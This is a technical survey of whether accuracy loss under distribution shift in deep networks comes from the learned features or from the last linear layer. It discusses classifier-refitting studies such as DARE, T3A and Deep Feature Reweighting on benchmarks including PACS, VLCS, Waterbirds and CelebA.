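# Where distribution shift resides in deep networks: feature extractor versus classifier, and the limits of classifier-only adaptation

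## Features, classifiers and how error under distribution shift is divided between them

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs may be used on sketches, or one trained on X-rays from a single hospital may be used at another. Accuracy usually drops. For a deep neural network, which passes each input through many layers, a further question is which layers the error comes from.

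Studies of where distribution shift resides usually split the network just before its last layer. The layers before the split form the feature extractor f, which maps an input x to a feature vector z = f(x). The layer that outputs z is called the penultimate layer. The last layer is the classifier, which computes one score per class, W z + c, where the matrix W has one row per class and the vector c has one constant per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls the feature extractor a "featurizer" but splits the network in the same place.

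Each row of W is as long as z and can be seen as a template for its class, with the corresponding entry of c added to the match score. The choice between two classes i and j depends only on the difference in their scores, (wᵢ − wⱼ)·z + cᵢ − cⱼ. Features can therefore move a long way under shift without changing a single prediction, provided they move in directions that don't affect these differences. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) also note this possibility in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*.

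Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the feature extractor and the classifier together to reduce the average loss on the training data. Test accuracy measures only their combined performance. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) criticized this limitation in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* and asked whether a network fails under shift because it learned the wrong features, or because it learned good ones and put a poor linear predictor on top.

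The answer matters in practice because the two parts differ so much in size. In a ResNet-50, a standard image network, z has 2,048 entries, so a seven-class classifier has 14,343 parameters, while the feature extractor has about 23.5 million. Refitting the classifier on fixed features is ordinary logistic regression, a convex problem for which a small labelled sample can be enough. Some methods, such as the test-time template adjuster (T3A), try to adapt the classifier without labels as the test data arrive. T3A replaces each template with an average of test features that the model has labelled itself. All such methods assume that z still contains the information the task needs, because no choice of W and c can make up for information missing from z.

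### Kinds of shift

The source is the distribution a network trains on, and the target is the shifted distribution. Five kinds of difference between them matter below.

**Input corruption**, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, degrades an image without changing its content. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines robustness to it as average accuracy over a set of corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs. This is less demanding than adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change an attacker could devise for a particular model.

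**Change of style or domain** covers cases where the same classes appear in a new style or have a new origin, such as sketches instead of photographs or images from a different camera. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) treats all the data as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution, with the source and target mixing them in different proportions. In domain generalization, the target domains have zero weight in the source, so the network has never seen them.

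In a **change of subpopulation**, as Koh and colleagues define it, every target domain occurs in training and only the proportions differ. They concede that the distinction from disjoint domains is not sharp, since a domain may be present in training but vanishingly rare. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, also use the term for subpopulations that are wholly absent from training, such as Dalmatians for a network whose examples of "dog" were all poodles and terriers. They build such shifts by grouping the classes of an existing dataset into broader ones, then splitting the original classes at random between source and target. Formally these domains are disjoint, but the target contains new varieties of an object rather than new ways of depicting it. The term here includes both uses.

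A **spurious correlation** is a link between the label and an irrelevant attribute that holds in training but breaks at test time. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form one group for each pairing of label and attribute and report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy of any group. Average accuracy can be high even when accuracy is very low on a small group in which the link fails.

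**Change of class proportions**, or label shift, occurs when p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector that remains in use during an outbreak, when more patients are ill but the illness looks the same on an X-ray. The paper contrasts label shift with covariate shift, where p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not.

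Changing c alone, with W and f fixed, can correct for label shift. If the softmax of the scores gives correct probabilities on the source, then adding log(q(y)/p(y)) to each class y's entry of c makes them correct on the target, where p and q are the source and target class proportions. For example, if pneumonia rises from 0.1% of patients to 5%, its score goes up by about 3.9 and the score for "healthy" goes down by 0.05.

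A factorisation by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, puts the last two kinds side by side. Split the input into core content v, which determines the label, and attributes a, which should not matter. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | x) = [P(v | y) / P(v)] × [P(a | y, v) / P(a | v)] × P(y).

A robust model should rely on the first factor. A spurious correlation inflates the second for some labels in training, and a change in class proportions alters the third. Yang and colleagues also consider attributes that never occur in training, where a model can rely only on the core content.

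Real datasets seldom contain one kind in isolation.

### The benchmarks

Eight image benchmarks recur in this literature. Li, Yang and colleagues built PACS because they found existing photo-only sets, including VLCS, too easy (*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, 2017). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz combined PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita into a common test suite, DomainBed, and the image counts below are theirs. Hendrycks and Dietterich made the two corruption sets, and Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds and defined the CelebA task. The table's descriptions of what differs between domains follow *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024).

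| Benchmark | Content | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 images, 7 classes; photos, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | Style |
| VLCS | 10,729 photographs, 5 classes, from four older datasets | The dataset of origin |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 images, 65 classes of everyday object; art, clipart, product shots, ordinary photos | Style |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 camera-trap photographs, 10 classes of wild animal, four locations | Camera location |
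| CIFAR-10-C | Small images in 10 classes, from CIFAR-10 | Corruption |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation images, 1,000 classes | Corruption: 15 types at 5 severities |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds and landbirds on pasted backgrounds; 4,795 training images | Link between bird and background |
| CelebA | Celebrity faces, blond or dark hair; 162,770 training images | Link between hair colour and gender |

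On the first four datasets, researchers train on three domains and test on the fourth, repeating this until each domain has been the test domain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of training on photos, art and cartoons and testing on sketches. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still uses all four datasets.

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds appear against land. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. The smallest training group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images. In CelebA, the smallest training group is blond men, with 1,387 images.

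Yang and colleagues find class imbalance and attribute imbalance in Waterbirds as well as the spurious correlation, so results on the dataset are not purely about spurious correlation. The dataset also labels three landbird species as waterbirds, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), so a network that classifies them correctly is marked wrong. More broadly, Koh and colleagues value constructed shifts of this kind for controlled experiments but warn that robustness to one shift may not carry over to another, especially to shifts that arise in deployment.

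### Dividing the error

Let E(g, f) be the share of target inputs that a network gets wrong when classifier g reads the features of extractor f. Write g₀ and f₀ for the pair that source training produced. Let g₁ be the linear classifier with the lowest target error on the frozen features of f₀, and let g₂ and f₂ together be the whole network, of the same architecture, with the lowest target error of all. Then

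E(g₀, f₀) = [E(g₀, f₀) − E(g₁, f₀)] + [E(g₁, f₀) − E(g₂, f₂)] + E(g₂, f₂).

The first bracket is the **classifier gap**, the error that would disappear if one replaced only the classifier, with full knowledge of the target. The second is the **feature gap**, the further error that would disappear if one replaced the features too. The remainder is the error that even the best network of that architecture would make, because the image can't be classified or the label is unreliable. "Classifier gap" and "feature gap" are working labels, not established terms.

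The equation holds for any shift because the middle terms cancel. Neither gap can be negative, because g₁ is by definition at least as good as g₀ on those features, and f₂ with g₂ is the best of a set of networks that includes f₀ with g₁.

Nobody can observe g₁ or the pair g₂, f₂, so researchers estimate them with target labels, using the experiment of Rosenfeld and colleagues as a model. Rosenfeld and colleagues train a network on the source domains and freeze its features. They then refit the last layer on labelled data from all domains, including the target, and compare it with a whole network trained on all domains, testing both on held-out images. A classifier refitted on a finite sample will generally perform worse than g₁, so this method tends to underestimate the classifier gap. The estimated feature gap can be too large or too small, and may be negative. A large gap is also not enough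 to locate the cause, since a new classifier can sometimes compensate for damage done in earlier layers.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the feature z is a single number, normally distributed with standard deviation 0.25 within each of two equally common classes, A and B. On the source, the mean of z is −1 for A and +1 for B. The classifier gives A the score −z and B the score z, which puts the threshold at 0. Each mean is four standard deviations from the threshold, so accuracy is above 99.99%.

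If the shift moves both means up by 1.5, to 0.5 and 2.5, B stays on the correct side of the threshold, but A's mean is now two standard deviations above 0 and only 2.3% of its inputs fall below 0. Accuracy drops to about 51%. The classes are exactly as far apart as before, and a threshold at 1.5 restores nearly 100% accuracy, so practically all of the error is classifier gap. In the notation above, moving the threshold changes c from (0, 0) to (1.5, −1.5) and leaves W unchanged. More generally, if a shift adds one fixed vector d to every feature vector, in any number of dimensions, replacing c with c − W d cancels it exactly.

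Suppose instead that both means land on 0.5. The two classes then have the same distribution, so for any threshold, the share of A below it and the share of B above it add up to 1. Accuracy is therefore 50% at every threshold, and the classifier gap is zero. If another network could separate the classes perfectly, the feature gap would be the full 50 percentage points.

The source classifier scores 51% in one case and 50% in the other, so accuracy alone would hardly distinguish them. A new threshold fixes the first case completely but does not improve the second.

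Both gaps can contribute to the error. If A is at 0.25 and B is at 0.75, the old threshold is 58% accurate and the best threshold, 0.5, is 84% accurate. The classifier gap accounts for 26 of the old threshold's 42 percentage points of error. The other 16 belong to the feature gap, if a better network could remove them.

When the two distributions coincide, a cleverer classifier would not help either. Xie and colleagues make the general point with the Bayes error, the error of an ideal rule that always picks the likeliest class given z, which is a floor for every classifier on those features, linear or not. For two classes with frequencies p₁ and p₂ they cite an upper bound on it,

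2p₁p₂ / (1 + p₁p₂Δ),

where Δ measures the distance between the features of the two classes. The bound falls as the classes move apart. With equal classes at distance zero it is one half, which is the actual error in the example.

The feature gap, however, depends on the error of the best *linear* classifier, which can be much higher than the Bayes error. If half of A sits at −1 and half at +1, with B at 0 and the same spread as before, the best single threshold gets about 73% right, while a rule that assigns B to a middle interval gets about 97%. The information is present in z in a form that a linear layer cannot use, and the feature gap alone would not show that it is there.

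### Where the fault might lie

Three positions compete over which of these pictures fits real networks.

The first view is that the error comes from the classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM may already learn features good enough for the target, and that the bottleneck is finding a linear predictor that uses them well. On this view, most real shifts are like the one that moved both means up by 1.5, and researchers should work on better last layers.

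A second position is that, for some shifts at least, early layers need correcting. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, sort shifts into input-level, feature-level and output-level, and expect these to be best handled by retraining the early, middle and last layers respectively. Image corruption changes local pixel patterns but leaves the structure of the scene intact, so the natural layers to retrain are those near the input, and the later layers can stay as they are. If only the mapping from features to labels has changed, the natural choice is the last layer. They reason that the process behind the data consists of separate mechanisms, any one of which can change while the rest stay fixed. A network that inverts this process to get from image to label should then need retraining only in the layers that correspond to the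 changed mechanism.

The remaining position is that the last feature layers have lost information. Source training favors keeping whatever separates the source classes in the layers just before the classifier, but nothing else, including distinctions that only the target requires. Those distinctions could be present in the middle layers and lost by z. The coinciding means would then accurately reflect the penultimate layer but be misleading about earlier layers. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the frozen output of a layer, can test this. If the position is right, a probe on some intermediate layer should do better on the target than one on z.

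## Evidence from domain generalization that the classifier is at fault

The strongest evidence against the classifier comes from domain generalization. Rosenfeld and colleagues ran their refitting experiment on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, a much larger collection whose six domains range from photographs to quick line drawings. For each target domain, they used this procedure:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50 by ERM on the source domains. Try five random hyperparameter settings and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out source images.
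2. Freeze the network and compute z for every image.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to these features by logistic regression, using labelled images from all domains, including the target.
4. Train a whole network on the same domains for comparison, and test both on target images that neither has trained on.

The new classifier beat the best methods of the time by about 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to the whole network and sometimes did better. If ERM had learned features that do not carry over to the target, the new classifier would have gained little and fallen well short of the whole network. On a few domains it stayed about 5 points behind, which Rosenfeld and colleagues still call comparable because the whole network had an advantage that would normally seem out of reach. They plot the accuracy for each domain but do not tabulate it.

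Unlike the ideal classifier g₁, the refitted classifier had to work on the source domains too, with a single set of templates, which is another reason to think the experiment understates what the features allow. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (2025) cites the experiment alongside similar findings for rare classes and spurious correlations, where retraining the last layer also helps.

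### Is it only the number of features?

With 2,048 features per image, a linear classifier might do well even if the features are mediocre. To control for this, Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated the refit on a network with equally long feature vectors that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned on the source domains. The refitted classifier often still beat ordinary ERM by a large margin, but usually by less than with fine-tuned features, and on DomainNet the pretrained features were clearly inadequate.

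Feature count alone therefore can't explain the result, and fine-tuning on the source domains must have added something useful on the target. But the control also shows that ERM deserves less credit, because on the smaller datasets much of what the new classifier used was already in the network before fine-tuning.

A second check used a shorter feature vector. The overall pattern held, but the refitted classifier's lead over ERM shrank when the vector was much shorter. The number of features therefore matters, though it is not the whole explanation.

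### Fine-tuning the classifier, the body or everything

Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021) ran a similar test in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, the paper that introduced T3A. They trained a ResNet-50 by ERM on the source domains, then fine-tuned it on labelled target data in three ways: the classifier only, the feature extractor only, or the whole network. On VLCS, average accuracy rose from 72.5% without fine-tuning to 82.9% when they fine-tuned only the classifier and 84.7% when they fine-tuned the whole network. By these figures, the classifier gap is 10.4 points and the feature gap is 1.8, so the classifier accounts for 85% of the error that fine-tuning the whole network removes.

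But the 72.5% looks like a misprint, because the paper's comparison of networks lists the same ResNet-50 at 75.5% on VLCS, and the network's scores on the four domains average almost exactly that. With 75.5% as the starting point, the classifier gap is 7.4 points, or 80% of the removable error. The table uses 75.5% and gives the paper's ResNet-50 results for all four datasets, with the gaps calculated from them.

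| Dataset | No fine-tuning | Classifier only | Body only | Whole network | Classifier gap | Feature gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 75.5 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 89.8 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| OfficeHome | 64.4 | 68.4 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 45.4 | 71.4 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 26.0 | 12.9 |

Averaged over the datasets, the classifier gap is 10.8 points and the feature gap is 6.7. This supports the main claim of Rosenfeld and colleagues, since a new last layer removes more than half of the removable error. But VLCS is the most favourable to that claim of the four datasets. On OfficeHome the feature gap is almost twice the classifier gap, and on TerraIncognita a feature gap of 13 points remains even after a very large gain from the new classifier. Some of that gain may have little to do with the appearance of the animals. If the mix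 of species differs between camera locations, a new classifier can improve accuracy just by changing the constants c.

The OfficeHome result probably understates the classifier gap. On its art domain, fine-tuning the classifier lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 58.1%, while fine-tuning the whole network raised it to 67.1%. The original classifier did better on the same features, so the fine-tuned one was not the best available. One reason may be that OfficeHome has only about 60 images per class in each domain. The learning rate, 0.00005, was also a default for fine-tuning whole networks and may have been too low for a linear layer alone.

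The classifier gap makes up a larger share of the removable error in larger networks. On OfficeHome, the share is 34% for the ResNet-50 and 74% for BiT-M-R152x2, a bigger residual network pretrained on more images. Over all four datasets, it rises from 62% to 75%. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the share is 88% on VLCS but only 44% on OfficeHome.

The "body only" column weakens the case for blaming the classifier alone. On every dataset, fine-tuning the feature extractor under the old classifier works as well as fine-tuning the whole network. The feature extractor has so many parameters that it can presumably shift its outputs to match the old classifier's templates. Changing either part can thus remove the same error, so a large classifier gap does not show which part caused it.

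### Two kinds of classifier error

The classifier gap is the sum of two components that call for different remedies. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) separates them by fitting two new classifiers on the frozen features, one to the target domains alone and one to the source and target domains together. If the joint classifier does worse on the target than the target-only one, the features are misaligned across domains, meaning that each domain is separable but no single linear classifier works well on all of them. If the joint classifier does well on the target and the original one does badly, a good common classifier exists but source training failed to find it, which the paper calls classifier non-invariance.

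In the one-dimensional example, the class means move from −1 and +1 to 0.5 and 2.5. The original threshold, 0, has a target error of 49%. The best common threshold, 0.75, reduces this to 8%. The best threshold for the target, 1.5, would misclassify nearly all of class B on the source. So 41 points of the classifier gap are non-invariance, which a better fixed classifier could have avoided, and 8 points are misalignment, which only adaptation to the target can remove.

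Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted their classifier to all domains together, so their gains show that a single classifier can work well across domains. Iwasawa and Matsuo fine-tuned theirs on the target domain alone, so the classifier gap they found may be partly due to features being misaligned between domains.

When Galstyan and colleagues applied their full decomposition, which also covers underfitting on the source and inseparable target features, no component was always the largest. The ranking changed with the method, dataset, regularization strength and length of training. This counts against the claim that the classifier is generally the bottleneck. However, they found that freezing the features and training only the classifier could improve generalization significantly, even with very basic algorithms, and they suggest tuning classifiers on rich features as a promising direction.

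They also found a drawback to the popular strategy of making features look the same in every domain. On Camelyon-17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, greater invariance was associated with worse features on unseen domains. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) attributes such failures to the loss of information needed for the target. In its tests, no baseline consistently beat ERM, and penalising the amount of information in the features could greatly reduce accuracy on PACS, especially when sketches were the target. The paper places the fault in the features, but its main examples are features altered by specialised methods, so ERM's own features could still be adequate.

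### Domain-Adjusted Regression

A good classifier is of little practical use if finding it requires target labels, so Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE), which trains a linear classifier on frozen features using only the source domains. Most earlier methods tried to make the feature extractor produce similar features in all domains, whereas DARE aligns the features after extraction.

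Let μₑ be the mean of z in source domain e, and Sₑ its covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. DARE first "whitens" each domain by replacing z with

Sₑ^(−1/2) (z − μₑ).

Every domain then has mean zero, and its features are uncorrelated with variance one. Differences in the position, scale and correlation of the features disappear, while the images keep their individual differences. Next, DARE looks for the matrix W that minimizes the total logistic loss on the whitened features,

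Σₑ Eₑ[ ℓ( W Sₑ^(−1/2) (z − μₑ), y ) ],

subject to the condition that, for every source domain e with k classes,

softmax( W Sₑ^(−1/2) μₑ ) = (1/k, …, 1/k).

The condition is used because the target's mean is unknown and can't be subtracted at test time. It forces the classifier to give all classes the same score at the mean of each source domain, so these means don't affect the prediction. This is meant to leave the target's mean with little influence too. With three source domains, the condition removes at most three of the classifier's 2,048 directions.

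The target's covariance is unknown as well, so DARE uses the average of the source domains' whitening matrices. This average is a good estimate for most domains of PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, with a normalized squared error below 0.1. The exception is sketches in PACS, where the error is 0.22.

DARE's theory assumes that all domains share a hidden representation ε, and that the label depends on ε in the same way in every domain. Each domain e has its own mean bₑ for ε and its own matrix Aₑ, which maps ε to the network's features, z = Aₑ ε. A further condition on the matrices makes it possible to recover them from the covariances. Under these assumptions, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that DARE has the smallest possible worst-case error against a restricted adversary. This adversary can shift the target's mean in directions in which the source means already differ, but can add only limited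 variation in new directions.

The guarantee assumes much of what is in dispute, because treating every domain as a linear transformation of one good representation already assumes that the features are adequate. The model also does not cover every shift that a new classifier could fix. In the one-dimensional example, both class means move up while the labels stay the same, which breaks the fixed rule between ε and the label. DARE trained on that source alone would leave the threshold at 0.

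There is some evidence that the alignment works. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the best linear classifier for each domain separately and measured how similar the templates were, where 1 means the same direction. On VLCS, whitening raised the average similarity from 0.20–0.44 to 0.59–0.72, depending on the target domain. On PACS, the similarity rose from roughly 0.8 to 0.9.

DARE improved accuracy much less than refitting the classifier with target labels, which had gained 10 to 15 points. Compared with an ERM classifier on the same features, DARE gained an average of 3.2 points on OfficeHome, 2.3 on DomainNet and 1.0 on PACS, but lost 0.2 on VLCS. On LabelMe, one of the four VLCS domains, it lost 3.6. Good linear classifiers may exist for most of these domains, but DARE achieves only a small part of the improvement they offer.

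Other methods also did better when they trained only the last layer. Invariant risk minimization, which seeks features for which the same classifier is best in every domain, had scored well below ERM on DomainNet when it trained whole networks, but it beat ERM on most of the dataset's domains when applied to frozen ERM features. However, much of the benefit seems to come from giving each source domain equal weight, since a simple reweighted ERM did about as well.

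DARE also has a version for unlabelled target data. It drops the condition on the means and replaces the guessed covariance with one measured on the target, without subtracting the target's mean or retraining the network. The error guarantee for this version requires on the order of the square of the feature length in samples, about 4.2 million for a ResNet-50, far more than PACS contains. This version did not outperform methods designed for adaptation with unlabelled data, and Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest the shortage of samples as a possible reason.

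### Results with newer backbones

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 98.6% on PACS, one of the older benchmarks, for a logistic regression trained without target data on frozen features from the largest CLIP model tested. OpenAI trained CLIP on images and their captions from the web. The ResNet-50 of Iwasawa and Matsuo reached 89.8% with a new classifier and 94.2% with the whole network fine-tuned on target labels. Better features therefore gave higher accuracy on PACS than either way of refitting the ResNet-50, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the older features were good enough and the classifier was what limited accuracy.

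The comparison is not entirely fair, because CLIP's training images very probably included many sketches and cartoons, so the "unseen" domain may not be unseen. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* raises the same doubt about recent progress across the field. The choice of classifier still matters with weaker features. On the smallest model in DINOv2, a family Meta trained on unlabeled images, the same regression averages 87.6% on PACS, and a variant that also uses information about the domain reaches 89.0%.

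Evidence from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is closer to the original claim. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) trains linear probes to read properties such as the positions of animals from images in two visual styles. The average correlation with the true values is 0.91 within a style but 0.65 when a probe fitted on one style is used on the other. The information is therefore present in both styles, but the probe transfers only partly. The experiment first subtracts each style's mean, so a simple displacement of the features can't explain the drop. A correction would have to change W as well as c.

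The number of labels used to refit the classifier can also affect whether the classifier or the feature extractor appears to be at fault. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) adapts OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to the scene dataset SUN. With all the training data, training only a new classifier reaches 76.1%, while fine-tuning the whole model reaches 73.7%. With 2% of the data, the new classifier reaches only 21.0%, while full fine-tuning reaches 34.8%. The same features seem adequate with all the data but seriously deficient with 2% of it. SUN is a new task for the model, so the result bears only indirectly on domain generalization.

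Two other papers question the linear last layer itself. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that a linear classifier, with one template per class, assumes that each class forms a single cluster, which may be false when a class combines several domains. The solution would still be a better classifier, but refitting a linear one could not show that it is needed. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds that probing an intermediate layer of a pretrained vision transformer can work better under distribution shift than probing the final layer.

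*Stranger Things* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of a limit to classifier-only adaptation. It tests how well models recognise objects that appear without their usual neighbours. With DINOv3 frozen and only a linear classifier trained, the gap between typical and atypical scenes is 23.9 points. The best augmentation of the training data cuts it to 6.0, so changing the classifier alone removes three quarters of the gap. Fine-tuning the whole network with a fuller version of the same method eliminates it. The paper attributes the remaining 6.0 points to the frozen features, which seem to encode which objects usually appear together. More pretraining data has not helped so far. With a standard classifier, the gap was 19.3 points for the first DINO model and 21.5 for DINOv2.

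## Evidence from spurious correlations that the classifier is at fault

When a spurious correlation breaks, the network has usually seen every kind of test image in training, unlike in domain generalization, but it has seen very few of some kinds. The Waterbirds training set, for example, has only 56 waterbirds on land. A network that misclassifies such birds may never have learned what a waterbird looks like, because the background was easier to use. Or it may have learned this but still given the background too much weight in the last layer. Researchers call the part of the input that determines the label, here the bird, the core feature, and the background the spurious feature.

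A linear classifier can rely on a spurious feature even when its other features separate the classes perfectly. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) sorted handwritten digits into two classes using fixed features that separate them perfectly. They then added a feature representing background colour, which tended to agree with the label in training and always disagreed with it at test time. The stronger the correlation in training, the lower the test accuracy, although the classifier did not need the colour feature. They trace the failure to a geometric skew and a statistical skew that the correlation creates in the data, and prove that on such easy tasks linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature when neither skew is present.

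That experiment had no feature extractor, so the failure could not have come from one. A deep network has to learn the core feature before its classifier can use it, and many researchers doubted that ordinary training would teach it the feature when a shortcut was available.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that it usually does. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

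1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary training set, without any rebalancing.
2. Discard the classifier, freeze the feature extractor and compute z for a held-out set with labels for both the class and the spurious attribute.
3. Keep all the images from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. In this balanced set, the background no longer predicts the bird.
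4. Rescale each feature to mean zero and variance one, then fit a new classifier by logistic regression. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws and average the resulting weights.

On Waterbirds, the new classifier is trained on about 500 images with 2,048 features each, so the penalty matters. Without it, worst-group accuracy drops from 92.9% to 87.7%.

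### Removing the background

Reweighting can work only if z contains the core feature. To check whether it does, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different strengths of spurious correlation. They tested each network on normal images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

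| Training images | Normal test images | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The training data for the network in the third row contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The network misclassifies most of its worst group on normal images, yet it recognises birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on such images. The result was similar when the networks classified the background and the bird was the spurious feature. At 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on normal images and 92.7% with the bird removed.

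The classifier is the same in both columns, so it must already give the bird some weight, but the background overrides it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a whole image is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions add up, a new W can reduce the background's contribution without changing the bird's.

The network in the last row was trained only on birds against grey, so it could not have learned the spurious correlation, but it still drops to 75.2% on normal images. Some of the drop in the other rows may therefore come from the clutter of real backgrounds rather than their correlation with the label.

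### Benchmark results

Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on Waterbirds and CelebA, and used BERT, a pretrained language model, to test it on two language datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "no" and "never" are spuriously linked to contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic group.

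The table compares DFR with ERM and group DRO. Group DRO, introduced by Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole network with extra weight on whichever group has the highest loss. It needs attribute labels for the entire training set, while DFR needs them only for the held-out set.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
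| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

If we take group DRO's performance as the best a whole network can achieve, the classifier accounts for practically all of the removable worst-group error on three of the datasets and three quarters of it on MultiNLI. But the best possible network may do much better than group DRO. On the two language datasets, both methods still misclassify more than a fifth of the worst group, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of that error better features would remove.

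The averages fall because they weight each group by its frequency in training, where the background really is a useful clue.

A fairer way to compare features is to give every network a new classifier. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used DFR to do this for networks trained by different methods. Across several problems, ERM features were highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as group DRO. The specialised methods therefore seem to help mainly by improving the last layer.

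Retraining more of the network on the balanced set did not help. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 93.1% when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer, 90.7% when they retrained the last block of layers, and 35.6% when they retrained everything from scratch. The from-scratch result is weak evidence about the original features, since 500 images are far too few to train a ResNet-50. Fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced set alone gave 89.3%.

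### Where the core feature is missing

Waterbirds networks start from ImageNet features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tested small networks with no pretraining. They used "Dominoes" images, which stack one picture above another. The top half is the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1, and these digits are very easy to tell apart. The bottom half is the core feature and comes in three versions: a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress from Fashion-MNIST, or a car or a truck from CIFAR-10. Each top digit is matched with one of the two bottom classes, and this match holds in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

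After training, they fitted a logistic regression to z on balanced data to see whether it could recover the bottom half. At 95% and 99% correlation, it did almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone, in all three versions. At 100%, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0% because they relied completely on the top half. The logistic regression still recovered the core feature well for digits and clothes, but not for cars and trucks.

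A control experiment further weakens the result at 100% correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on only the top half of the images, which excluded the core feature, and then refitted the last layer on complete images. Accuracy was 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for cars and trucks, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained on complete images at 100% correlation were clearly more accurate than the control only for digits, at 99%. For clothes, the two were about equal. Features learned from images of 0 and 1 are apparently enough to tell a coat from a dress, so high accuracy after refitting does not prove that the network learned anything about clothes in its original training.

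We would expect this from the training loss. When the top half predicts the label perfectly, learning the bottom half does not reduce the loss. Exceptions in even 1% of the images are enough to change that.

The gap that remains with a new classifier also depends on how strong the correlation is. In a test with coloured digits in five classes, a small network reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.5% when colour and class were unrelated. With a correlation of 80%, ERM scored 85.1% and DFR 93.8%, so a new classifier removed nearly all of the loss. At 99.5%, ERM scored 0% and DFR 80.4%, and at 100% DFR scored 77.3%. A new classifier still recovered most of the accuracy at these two levels, but it fell 14 to 17 points short of the 94.5%, presumably because the features were worse.

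### How much comes from pretraining

On Waterbirds, much of the core feature comes from ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR on three kinds of feature extractor:

| Feature extractor | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the dataset | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Trained on the dataset only | 53.9 | 85.0 |

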